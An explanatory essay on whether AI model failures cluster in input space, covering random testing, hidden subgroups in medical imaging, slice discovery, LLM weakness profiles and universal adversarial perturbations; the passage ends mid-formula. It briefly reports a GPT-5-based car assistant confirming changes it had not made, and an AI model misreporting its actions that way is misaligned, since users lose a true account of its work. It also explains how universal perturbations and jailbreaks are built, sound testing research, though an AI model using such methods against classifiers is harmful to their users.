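# Are the Failures of AI Models Clustered or Scattered Across Their Inputs?

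## What it means for failures to be clustered

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure adjusted on examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "school bus". A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and returns more text. A game-playing agent takes a position and returns a move. All of them fail on some inputs, and developers usually cannot list those inputs in advance because nobody wrote the rule that produces the error. Instead, they test the model, collect the errors they find, and try to repair them.

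Finding one error helps a tester find many others if the errors are clustered in a few regions of the input space, and a single repair may then fix them all. If the errors are instead scattered thinly among inputs that the model handles correctly, the tester learns little from each one, and repairing it leaves nearly all the others in place. Software testers debated this long before neural networks became common, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI models.

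### Failure set and failure rate

A program's input space is the set of all inputs it could receive, arranged so that similar inputs are near one another. For a program that takes two numbers, the input space is a plane and each input is a point on it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is also a point, with 150,528 coordinates, because each pixel has three brightness values.

The failure set is the set of inputs on which a model gives a wrong or unsafe output. Someone has to decide which outputs are wrong, which is easy for arithmetic but often contestable for a chatbot's answer. The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution falls in the failure set. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) uses the simplest distribution, in which every input is equally likely, so the failure rate is the number of failing inputs divided by the number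 of all inputs. If a tester then draws inputs at random, with repeats allowed, the average number of tests needed to hit the first failure is 1 divided by the failure rate.

A model's failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs over which it is measured. A chatbot may fail on a tiny share of its ordinary traffic and on a large share of the prompts that attackers write. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the intended failure, so it is in effect a failure rate measured over attacks.

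Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one occasion and a harmful reply on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each prompt an elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. They found that this probability is small but non-zero for many prompts, including jailbreaks that seem not to work. To decide which prompts belong to the failure set, the tester therefore has to choose a threshold, say 50 per cent, and include the prompts whose probability exceeds it.

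A failure set defined by a threshold can leave out risk that is spread across many prompts. Suppose that 1,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 0.1 per cent. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the failure set is empty. Yet if users send each prompt once, the chance of at least one bad answer, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If instead one of the 1,000 prompts always fails and the rest never do, the expected number of bad answers is still one, but the failure set now contains a prompt that a developer could find and study. In the measurements by Jones and colleagues, much of the risk in deployment often comes from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

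### Blocks, strips and points

A failure rate gives the size of the set of failing inputs but not its shape. In the 1990s, F. T. Chan and colleagues sorted the shapes they saw in ordinary faulty programs into three patterns. In the block pattern, the failing inputs fill one or a few compact regions. In the strip pattern, they form a long, narrow band. In the point pattern, they are isolated inputs or very small regions scattered over the whole input space.

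Strips of failures often come from a misplaced threshold. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that takes two numbers x and y between 0 and 10 and tests whether x + y > 3 when it should test whether x + y > 4. The program fails on exactly the inputs whose sum is more than 3 but no more than 4, a diagonal band that covers 3.5 per cent of the square of possible inputs. The example also helps explain failures in classifiers, where a decision boundary is the surface in input space at which the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. The faulty program has its boundary in the wrong place, and it fails on the inputs between that boundary and the correct one.

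Blocks and strips seem to be more common than points, at least in conventional software. Some of the most direct evidence comes from *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993), which examined two programs that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. Bishop started from known failures and plotted the failing inputs in two-dimensional slices around each one. The failing inputs for all 30 defects formed contiguous regions, though many of the regions were angular and elongated. One defect caused failures on only 1 in 10,000 random inputs but filled some of the slices entirely, because it depended on just one or two input variables and the others could take any value.

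Bishop also explains why failures would form continuous regions. A program is a chain of functions. If one of them is wrong over a continuous range of values, and the functions that feed it are smooth, then the inputs leading to that range also form a continuous region. If the earlier functions are discontinuous, one internal fault can cause failures in many separate regions of the input space. He concedes that his programs were simple and that many of the faults were large ones caught during development, which are probably easier to find, and perhaps more compact, than those left in a finished product.

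The argument applies only partly to neural networks. They are also chains of functions, mostly continuous ones, so a misclassified photograph will normally have a small neighbourhood of nearly identical photographs that the network also gets wrong. At a fine enough scale, then, almost any failure is a region. The open questions are how many regions there are and whether they are large enough for one failure to help find the next.

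Adaptive random testing was designed to exploit the contiguity of failures. If failures form regions, so do correct results, and a test close to one that the program has already passed is likely to pass as well. Chen and colleagues therefore drew ten random candidates at each step and ran the one whose nearest already executed test was farthest away. On twelve small numerical programs with planted errors, this reduced the average number of tests needed to find the first failure by 1 to 52 per cent, and by more than a third in nine of the twelve.

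The saving looks less impressive once computing time is counted. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 deliberately altered programs and concluded that the distance calculations make the method too slow for most practical uses. The possible saving is also limited. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing*, report a proof that even a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure regions, but not their location, can at best halve the number of tests that random testing needs.

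Knowing roughly where to look can help testers find failures much faster. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested agents that had learned simulated control tasks by trial and reward. They guessed that failures would gather at the hardest starting conditions and tested those first. In a moon-landing task, they needed about 70 tests on average to find a first failure, compared with 533 for random testing. They then mapped the failures of agents from eight training algorithms in three simple environments and found blocks of failures at the hard starting conditions and scattered failures elsewhere. They did not attempt the map for a simulated humanoid, whose starting conditions have 47 dimensions. Testing just two values per dimension would involve about 140 trillion combinations.

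### One failure rate, three shapes

Suppose the possible inputs are the points in a square with sides of length 1, all equally likely, and failures fill 0.1 per cent of its area. The failures could form one square block with sides of about 0.0316, one horizontal strip that is 0.001 high and crosses the whole square, or 1,000 squares with sides of 0.001, scattered at random.

In each case, random testing needs 1,000 tests on average to find the first failure, and 3,000 tests have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A tester therefore can't tell from the number of tests needed how the failures are arranged.

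The difference appears after the first hit. Suppose the tester moves 0.01 away in a random direction and tests again. Then suppose a developer repairs everything within 0.05 of the hit.

| Arrangement | Average tests to first hit | Chance that the point 0.01 away also fails | Share of failures that the repair removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 1,000 | 63% | 100% |
| One strip | 1,000 | 3% | about 10% |
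| 1,000 specks | 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1% |

If the failures form a block, a few more tests around the first failure found will trace the block's outline. If they form a strip, most neighbouring tests pass, but once the tester happens to move along the strip, every test fails. If they are scattered specks, tests near a failure are no more likely to fail than tests elsewhere. Repairing the speck that was found lowers the failure rate only from 0.1 to about 0.099 per cent, so the developer must expect to run another thousand or so tests before finding the next failure.

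The shape of the failure region also determines how much the failure rate changes when the users change. If all the inputs came from a small square with sides of 0.1 that contained the block, the failure rate would rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and if they all came from elsewhere in the input space, it would be zero. With the specks, it would stay near 0.1 per cent wherever the inputs came from. Bishop found a related effect when he changed the inputs of his reactor programs by small random steps, as a sensor reading might change. The long-run failure rate hardly changed, but the chance of a failure fell steadily the longer a program had run without one, because its inputs had moved away from the bad region.

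### Four senses of "clustered"

So far, "clustered" has meant that failing inputs are contiguous in input space, so small changes to one failing input lead to others. What counts as a small change is clear enough for numbers, but for text it depends on the chosen measure of distance, and the obvious measures can mislead. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that checks dates. Measured by the number of changed characters, "2019-01-31" is very close to "2019-01-3X" and far from "1998-12-24", but the program follows the same path through its code for the two real dates and a different path for "2019-01-3X".

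Failures can also lie along only a few directions, as the strip does and as Bishop's faults did when they depended on one or two variables. For neural networks, this kind of clustering matters most with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, to make a model get them wrong. The attacker starts from a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a direction in which a short step crosses the decision boundary. The input space of such photographs has 150,528 independent directions. If only a handful of them lead to errors, and the same handful works from one photograph to the next, then the failures have much in common even though the photographs are far apart.

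A third possibility is that failures lie close together in the model's representation. At every layer, a network represents each input as a list of numbers, and two prompts with no words in common can have nearly the same list. Glitch tokens are an example. A token is a word or piece of a word in a language model's vocabulary, and glitch tokens make the model produce erratic output. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) traces the first systematic account to Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who found in 2023 that a set of such tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 clustered near the centre of the embedding space, the space of the lists of numbers a model first uses to encode its tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) used this pattern to search for glitch tokens, linking each token to its nearest neighbours in that space and looking for suspicious groups. The pattern has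 limits, and a later detector avoids relying on it by looking for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next.

Finally, failures can be clustered in the sense that they fit one human description. When the description picks out a group of inputs on which a model does worse than average, such as photographs taken at night, the group is called a slice. The description can also be of the error itself. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) sorted the failures of a car-control assistant running on GPT-5 into five types, including requests it only partly carried out and changes it confirmed but had not made. These types are useful to an engineer, but failures of the same type need not resemble each other inside the model or share a cause. *ProbeLLM* (2026) defines a failure mode more strictly, requiring the cases to share an error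 mechanism, and its method assumes that weaknesses form coherent regions in a space of numerical encodings.

Even in a program of a few lines, failures can be clustered in one sense and scattered in another. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the point pattern with a program that takes two whole numbers and subtracts them instead of adding them whenever both are divisible by 4. If both numbers range from 1 to 100, 625 of the 10,000 pairs fail. These failures are scattered in input space, since every pair next to a failing one gives the right answer. But they all fit one short description, and they are identical inside the program when it checks for divisibility, because both numbers in each pair leave a remainder of 0. A tester who tried the inputs next to a failure would find no others, while a programmer who read the code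 could correct all 625 by changing one sign.

Nobody can yet read a neural network in that way. So even if its failures look scattered in one space, they may be clustered in another.

### What a patch needs

A patch is a change to a model, or to the filters around it, meant to remove a known failure and others like it. To make one, the developer must be able to describe the region of inputs where these failures occur. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) shows how to derive this description from a single failing input when the inputs are numbers. The procedure steps outward from that input until a test passes, then turns back with half the step size, closing in on the region's edge. Repeating this in several directions gives points on or near the edge, and a few inequalities describe the area between them. The basic procedure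 assumes that there is only one failure region and that it has no dents or holes. One version searches in two directions for every dimension, which for a photograph would mean over 300,000 directions from each failing input.

The description must also cover failures that nobody has found yet. A list of the failing inputs seen so far is precise, but it doesn't help with new ones. For the same reason, a developer who blocks only the exact wording of a jailbreak achieves little if a paraphrase still works.

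The region should also contain few harmless inputs. The repair in the square, a disc around the first hit, removed the whole block, but about 87 per cent of the disc's area had been working correctly. Measuring the block's edges first would avoid removing most of that working area. This would not help with the specks, because they are spread evenly, so discs that covered half of them would also cover about half of the square. A chatbot filter can fail in the same way. A filter that refused every prompt with the word "chlorine" would stop some requests for help with making a poison gas, but it would miss those that avoid the word and turn away people with questions about swimming pools.

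Developers can also repair a region of inputs where a model fails without describing that region themselves. In adversarial training, they produce attacks against the model and train it on them, paired with the correct responses. The training procedure determines how far the new behaviour extends, so nobody has to specify where the region ends. The repair must still cover new failures without damaging the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, but developers can no longer check this by reading a rule. They have to test the model on both new attacks and ordinary inputs.

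## Errors on ordinary inputs: finding the groups a model gets wrong

Many of a model's errors occur on ordinary inputs that nobody designed to make it fail. A developer typically has a labelled test set, a list of the cases the model got wrong and an average score. The average score doesn't show whether those cases have anything in common. In medical imaging they sometimes do, with serious consequences.

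### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax and other conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, meaning it had an 87 per cent chance of ranking a randomly chosen image with the condition above one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain but only 0.77 for those without one. Because 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients already under treatment. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the network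 did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for cases where a class such as "pneumothorax" contains unlabelled subgroups, and poor results on one of them disappear in the average. A radiologist noticed the missing drains by looking through the network's errors. Researchers can also list the subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly, as the team did for a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1 per cent of all fractures, but only 91.1 per cent of those through the neck of the thigh bone and 90 per cent of those the radiologist marked as subtle.

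They also tried to find the subgroups automatically with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups around central points. They applied it to the network's representation of each image just before the output, then compared a group with many errors to a group with few. For pneumothorax, 17 per cent of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, against 84 per cent in the low-error group. The method found nothing useful on X-rays of limbs. On these, the network did much worse on degenerative joint disease (0.76) than on abnormal images overall (0.91), partly because many of the diseased joints were labelled "normal". But the disease made up 12 per cent of the high-error group and 8 per cent of the low-error group, so the grouping hardly separated it.

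Both subgroups make sense to a radiologist, but only the drains stood out in the network's representation. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, so a search in a network's own representation can miss failures that such variation causes. Hospital records don't always reveal these failures either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the subgroups that matter clinically do not always match the information developers have about each image.

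### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, turned the search for such subgroups into a formal problem. Each input X has a correct label Y and belongs to some of k slices. Membership of slice j is written Sⱼ, which is 1 for inputs in the slice and 0 for the rest. Each slice must match a concept that an expert would recognise. A model h underperforms on slice j if

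E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | Sⱼ = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | Sⱼ = 0] − ε

Here ℓ is a performance score such as accuracy, E is the average, and ε is the smallest gap that matters in the application. The condition holds when the average score inside the slice is more than ε below the average outside it.

A slice discovery method receives the model and a set of labelled examples, but not the slice memberships. It returns several slicing functions, each of which takes an input with its label and gives 1 or 0. The method succeeds if, for every true slice Sᵤ, at least one slicing function ψᵥ satisfies

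P(Sᵤ = 1 | ψᵥ(X, Y) = 1) > β

In other words, more than a share β of the examples that the function picks out must really belong to the slice.

This definition assumes that failures are clustered, since the model must underperform on all k slices. It also measures purity but not coverage. A function could pass by picking ten photographs from a slice of a thousand, and errors outside every slice don't affect the result.

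### How Domino finds and names slices

Domino first embeds the inputs, turning each one into a list of numbers. For photographs it uses CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, which produces similar lists for a picture and a caption that describes it.

It then fits a mixture model, a statistical description of the test set as a blend of slices. Each slice has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, along with its own probabilities for the correct label and for the classifier's prediction. The weight of an example in slice j is proportional to

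P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ

where z is the example's embedding, y its correct label and ŷ the prediction. The fitting procedure adjusts the slices until they make the observed data as likely as possible. The exponent γ balances appearance against error. With γ at zero, Domino would group photographs by appearance alone. With a very high γ, it would gather everything that the classifier had confused in the same way, whatever the pictures showed. A good setting might isolate empty skies that a bird detector had labelled as birds.

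Finally, Domino names each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, which leaves what is distinctive about the slice. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases and returns the one whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result.

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed known weak slices, so they planted them. They built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some they made a subgroup rare in the training data. In others they introduced a misleading correlation or mislabelled up to 30 per cent of a subgroup. They used a trained model only if its accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the planted slice. Because such a model might also have unplanted weaknesses, they added simulated models whose other errors fell at random.

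Domino identified 36 per cent of the planted slices, while earlier methods found less than a quarter. On photographs, the first name it suggested for a slice was correct, or a synonym of the correct name, in 35 to 41 per cent of settings, depending on the kind of fault. Because Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the slices known to exist, a search that finds none is poor evidence that a model's errors are scattered.

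How easily the failures could be found as a group depended heavily on the choice of representation. On photographs with trained models, the share of the ten top-ranked examples that belonged to the planted slice was nearly 15 percentage points higher with embeddings from CLIP or another large image model than with the failing classifier's own. The gap was much smaller when the fault was a misleading correlation. This fits the chest-drain case, because a classifier that relies on a feature has to represent it.

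### Wrong for the same reason

A group of errors with one description may still have several causes. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore require the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason", and they look for the reason in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example z would change if the developer removed a training example t and retrained the model. The loss is the numerical penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction. The estimate is

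I(t, z) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L lists how the loss on an example changes with each of the model's parameters, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. The influences of all training examples on z form a long list, which serves as the explanation of that prediction. Two errors count as having the same cause if their lists are similar.

Such a list is as long as the training set, so InfEmbed compresses it, typically to 100 numbers, and runs k-means on the results. A simplified case shows what brings two examples together. If only the last layer of the network counts, examples 1 and 2 tend to join the same group when

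(y₁ − p₁)·(y₂ − p₂) × (x₁·x₂)

is large. Here x is the last-layer representation, y the correct label and p the list of predicted probabilities. The examples need similar representations and similar mistakes.

InfEmbed did better than the Domino method in eight of nine combinations of data and fault on the Domino benchmark. Some of its groups would surprise a human. One group from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that contributed most to these errors all showed a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake. Someone looking for a shared description would not have put the two classes together, but a developer correcting the training data would need to know that they belong together.

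### Clusters from scattered errors

The main objection to all these methods is that k-means divides any set of points into as many groups as the user requests, even if the points are scattered at random. Suppose a model fails at random on 10 per cent of 10,000 images, and an algorithm divides the images into 100 groups of 100. The average group contains 10 errors, but the worst will typically contain about 18 and look like a real weakness. The risk is greater for Domino and InfEmbed because both use the correct labels and the model's predictions to form their groups, so they can put errors together even if the inputs have little else in common.

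New data can expose a false group. In the example, the error rate of the worst group would fall back to about 10 per cent on fresh images. Another check is to run tests with planted faults, as Wang and colleagues did using SpotCheck, a set of artificial images with known blind spots. InfEmbed found 91 per cent of the blind spots, but 15 per cent of the groups it reported were false. Domino found 64 per cent, and 7 per cent of its reported groups were false.

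Neither check covers the step in which a person looks at a group and decides what it has in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested that step on a network that recognised objects in everyday photographs, without planting any faults. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from a rival method called PlaneSpot, and four random samples of photographs in which the network had missed the object. The random samples were the baseline, representing what a developer would see by simply looking through a list of errors.

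The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 of the 60 slices without knowing which method had produced them. They first saw 40 random photographs of the object and the network's average accuracy on it. Then they saw the top 20 photographs in the slice, with the errors outlined in red. They described a group of photographs on which they thought the network did badly, marked the photographs that fitted their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three participants judged each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

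To test a hypothesis, the researchers searched for more photographs that matched it, checked them by hand and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of photographs of the same object. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the hypotheses.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Average number of matching photographs, out of 20 |
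|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Slices from both Domino and PlaneSpot had more matching photographs than the random errors did, by a statistically significant margin, but only Domino's led to a significantly higher share of correct hypotheses. Even with the random errors, which no algorithm had sorted, 35 per cent of people's hypotheses were correct. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the comparison photographs were the 100 that CLIP rated closest to a plain description of the object. These were probably clear, typical views, and many unusual groups would look weak beside them.

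A slice that was easy to describe was no more likely to reveal a real weakness. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a participant's description, 60 per cent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 per cent for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select the errors from a group and leave out the successes. For instance, a slice might show 20 giraffes behind trees that the network missed, even though the network detected most other giraffes behind trees. Participants also often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three descriptions differed for 30 per cent.

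### Weakness profiles of language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem with benchmarks, large sets of test questions that usually yield one score. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the score with a weakness profile, a list of skills the model is bad at. It uses a language model to name the skill each question requires, then groups similar skills into broader ones to form a tree. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1 per cent of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1 per cent of those involving geometry with trigonometry.

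Such a profile can guide further training. When Zeng and colleagues generated training questions aimed at a small model's weak skills, the model's accuracy on the benchmark rose 2.5 times as much as it did with questions aimed at mathematics in general. But a low score can also reflect how answers are judged. In a public contest where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a group of sensitive topics. The group contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

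Zeng and colleagues apply a statistical test to each group but do not correct for the number of tests, so some apparent weaknesses could be due to chance. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem more directly by finding weak groups on one half of a benchmark and measuring them on the other. A language model proposes ways to divide the questions without seeing how the tested models answered. A scoring rule then selects the division that best separates questions by the models' results, and the process repeats within each group.

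On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, the five models tested scored 1.4 to 12.3 points lower on their weak groups than they did overall. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, the gap was 20 to 33 points. It may be larger partly because BBH consists of separate kinds of puzzle. In a control experiment, choosing among the proposed divisions at random reduced the average gap from 13.6 points to 1.5. If errors were unrelated to the content of the questions, careful selection would have done no better than random choice on the unseen half, so at least some of the weak groups are real.

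Models do not always do very badly on their weak groups, though. GPT-5.4 had an error rate of 14.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro as a whole and about 20 per cent on its weak groups, so a developer who knew the groups would find errors only slightly faster than by testing at random. Knowing the groups would help more on BBH, where GPT-5.4's error rate was 27 per cent overall and 59 per cent on its weak groups.

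Other researchers sort errors by kind instead of by topic. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) builds a catalogue from about 7,000 failures by 83 models and assigns each error to the most appropriate category, so even an isolated error ends up in a group. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) warns against confusing such categories with the underlying failure modes, which nobody can measure directly. The results can also depend on arbitrary choices. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of twelve models in eleven languages, half of the failures fitted more than one category. Changing the order of two tests in the sorting procedure changed the most common category for eleven of the twelve models.

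### What share of the errors falls in the groups

A model can have a real weakness on one group of inputs and still make most of its errors on other inputs. The studies of slices and skills mostly report how much worse a model does within a group, and seldom report what share of all its errors the group contains. That share can be calculated for three cases from figures published by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues.

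| Groups | Share of test cases | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures through the neck of the thigh bone | 13% of fractures | about 60% of missed fractures |
| 25 groups of ImageNet photographs | 19% | about 40% |
| 9 groups of news articles | 6% | about 92% |

The fracture figure is the most useful to a tester, because a radiologist can recognise the group without knowing what the network predicted. But the figure is based on very few errors, because the network missed only about 12 of 643 fractures, and about 7 of those misses were in this group.

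The figure for news articles is weaker evidence of clustering than it looks, because it depends heavily on the method. The model sorted articles into four topics, so it could confuse one topic with another in only twelve ways. InfEmbed used the correct labels and had 25 groups, enough to separate most errors from correct answers by the type of confusion alone. A developer cannot use the groups to predict which new articles the model will get wrong. The labels may also be wrong in the largest group that Wang and colleagues describe, which holds 139 articles about companies such as Google and Intel. The model classified these articles as business, but most were labelled as science and technology.

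*ProbeLLM* measures more directly how clustered the failures of language models are. Its clustering algorithm groups failures in dense regions and leaves isolated ones out. Across five models, 32 to 51 per cent of failures belonged to no cluster. Newer models had fewer clusters, with 16 for GPT-3.5 and 5 for GPT-5.2. But the error rate fell almost as steeply, from 75 to 29 per cent, so the number of failures per cluster changed little.

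Even these shares depend on how the failures were collected. The *ProbeLLM* search starts from benchmark questions and tries variations on those that the model gets wrong, which produces groups of similar failures. For the same small Llama model, 37 per cent of the failures found by this search were isolated, compared with 61 and 77 per cent for two other search methods. To find out how clustered a deployed chatbot's errors are, a developer would need to check every answer in a random sample of its ordinary conversations.

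## Universal perturbations: one change that fools a classifier on most images

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that makes a model fail on most inputs it is added to. The resulting adversarial examples have that change in common, whereas the photographs in a slice have something in common before anyone alters them.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports such alterations for six leading image classifiers of the time, all trained on ImageNet. The networks are now old, but much of the later work starts from this result and the paper's explanation for it.

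### How the 2016 algorithm works

The algorithm builds a perturbation v from a set of photographs, in this case 10,000, or about ten per class. It starts with v at zero and takes the photographs one at a time. If adding v already changes the network's label for a photograph, the algorithm moves on. If not, it calculates the shortest extra step that would push the altered photograph across the decision boundary, and adds that step to v. Whenever v exceeds a size limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector within the limit. It goes through the set several times, until v satisfies

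‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the network's label for photograph x, ξ is the size limit, and δ is the share of photographs that may keep their labels.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried two size limits. The first allowed no pixel value to change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The second limited the length of v, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 2,000. The average photograph has a length of about 50,000, computed the same way from its pixel values. People can barely see changes within either limit.

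They then added v to 50,000 photographs that the algorithm had not used and measured the fraction whose predicted label changed. The table gives this fraction, called the fooling rate, under the pixel limit.

| Network used to compute v | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 40–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46–51% |
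| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 54–74% |

Every perturbation therefore transferred to some extent, meaning that it also worked on networks other than the one it was found on. Even with only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, the algorithm produced a perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's label for more than 30 per cent of images.

A changed label is not always a new error, since the network may already have been wrong. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) therefore measured accuracy. The 2016 algorithm reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 70.9 to 36.0 per cent, and the paper's own faster method reduced it to 22.5 per cent. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists later methods that raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 78 to 97 per cent. One of these methods reached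 89 per cent using artificial jigsaw patterns instead of photographs.

The wrong answers are clustered too. The perturbation made GoogLeNet assign one of a few dominant labels to photographs from most classes, although the algorithm that computed it was not told to target those labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the input space and are therefore easy to reach from almost anywhere.

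Universal perturbations fool a classifier more often on some classes than on others. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, calculated a separate perturbation for each class directly from a network's weights. They left out the non-linear steps, which reduces the network to a single matrix, and derived the perturbation from that matrix. On VGG-16, these perturbations fooled the network on 46 per cent of photographs on average, but the rate was below 20 per cent for 77 classes and above 80 per cent for 37. The rates for the same class on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 differed by only 11 percentage points on average, so a class that is vulnerable in one network tends to be vulnerable in the other.

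### Measuring the directions of the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for an explanation in the orientation of the decision boundary near each photograph. The shortest step r(x) from a photograph x to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, so it is called a normal. If the normals near different photographs pointed in unrelated directions, no fixed vector added to every photograph could fool the classifier much more often than random noise.

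Random noise is an inefficient attack in a space with many dimensions. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random vector's length points along any given direction, so the vector has to be about √d times as long as r(x), the shortest step to the boundary. For these photographs √d is nearly 400, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a length of about 20,000, which implies a shortest step of about 50. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is therefore about 40 times as long as a step tailored to one photograph, but only a tenth as long as random noise with the same effect.

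To see whether the normals were related, they scaled each one to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

The singular values of N, from largest to smallest, measure how strongly the normals line up along each of several perpendicular directions. If the boundary were one flat surface, all the normals would be parallel and only one singular value would be nonzero. If the normals pointed in random directions, the values would decline slowly. For CaffeNet they declined quickly, which suggests that most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space.

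Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by drawing a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular directions. It changed the classifier's labels for nearly 38 per cent of photographs not used to find those directions. Random vectors of the same length from the whole space changed 10 per cent, and the algorithm's perturbation changed 85 per cent.

The 100 directions are less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 150,000 in the input space, so the normals have a lot in common. The test does not show how many directions the normals share, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the number 100 themselves. They attribute the gap between 38 and 85 per cent to the algorithm's search for the best direction in the subspace, whereas their test picked one at random. A year later they proposed that the curvature of the boundary also matters.

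### Shared curvature

If the boundary between two classes is flat, adding the same vector v to every image can fool the classifier on only one of the classes. A v that moves photographs of cats to the dog side also moves photographs of dogs further from the cat side. When the classes are equally common, v can therefore fool the classifier on only about half of the photographs, and fooling it on the rest requires −v.

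Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, proved one theorem for flat boundaries and another for curved ones. Both take the distance from each photograph to the boundary as 1. In the flat case, if nearly all the normals to the boundary lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, some vector of length proportional to √m changes the label of almost every photograph when either added or subtracted. In trained networks, however, m is typically larger than the number of classes, so the guaranteed length is too large to account for perturbations as small as those they had found.

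For the curved case, imagine standing near the wall of a round room. A person who walks sideways, at right angles to the shortest path to the wall, soon reaches it whether they go left or right. Beside a straight wall they could walk for ever. The boundary has positive curvature when it bends around the photograph in this way. Suppose that, for almost every photograph, the curvature is at least κ along most directions in one shared subspace of m dimensions. The theorem then guarantees a single vector that changes almost every label and whose length is at most

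√(2 log(2/δ)/m) × 1/κ + 1/√κ

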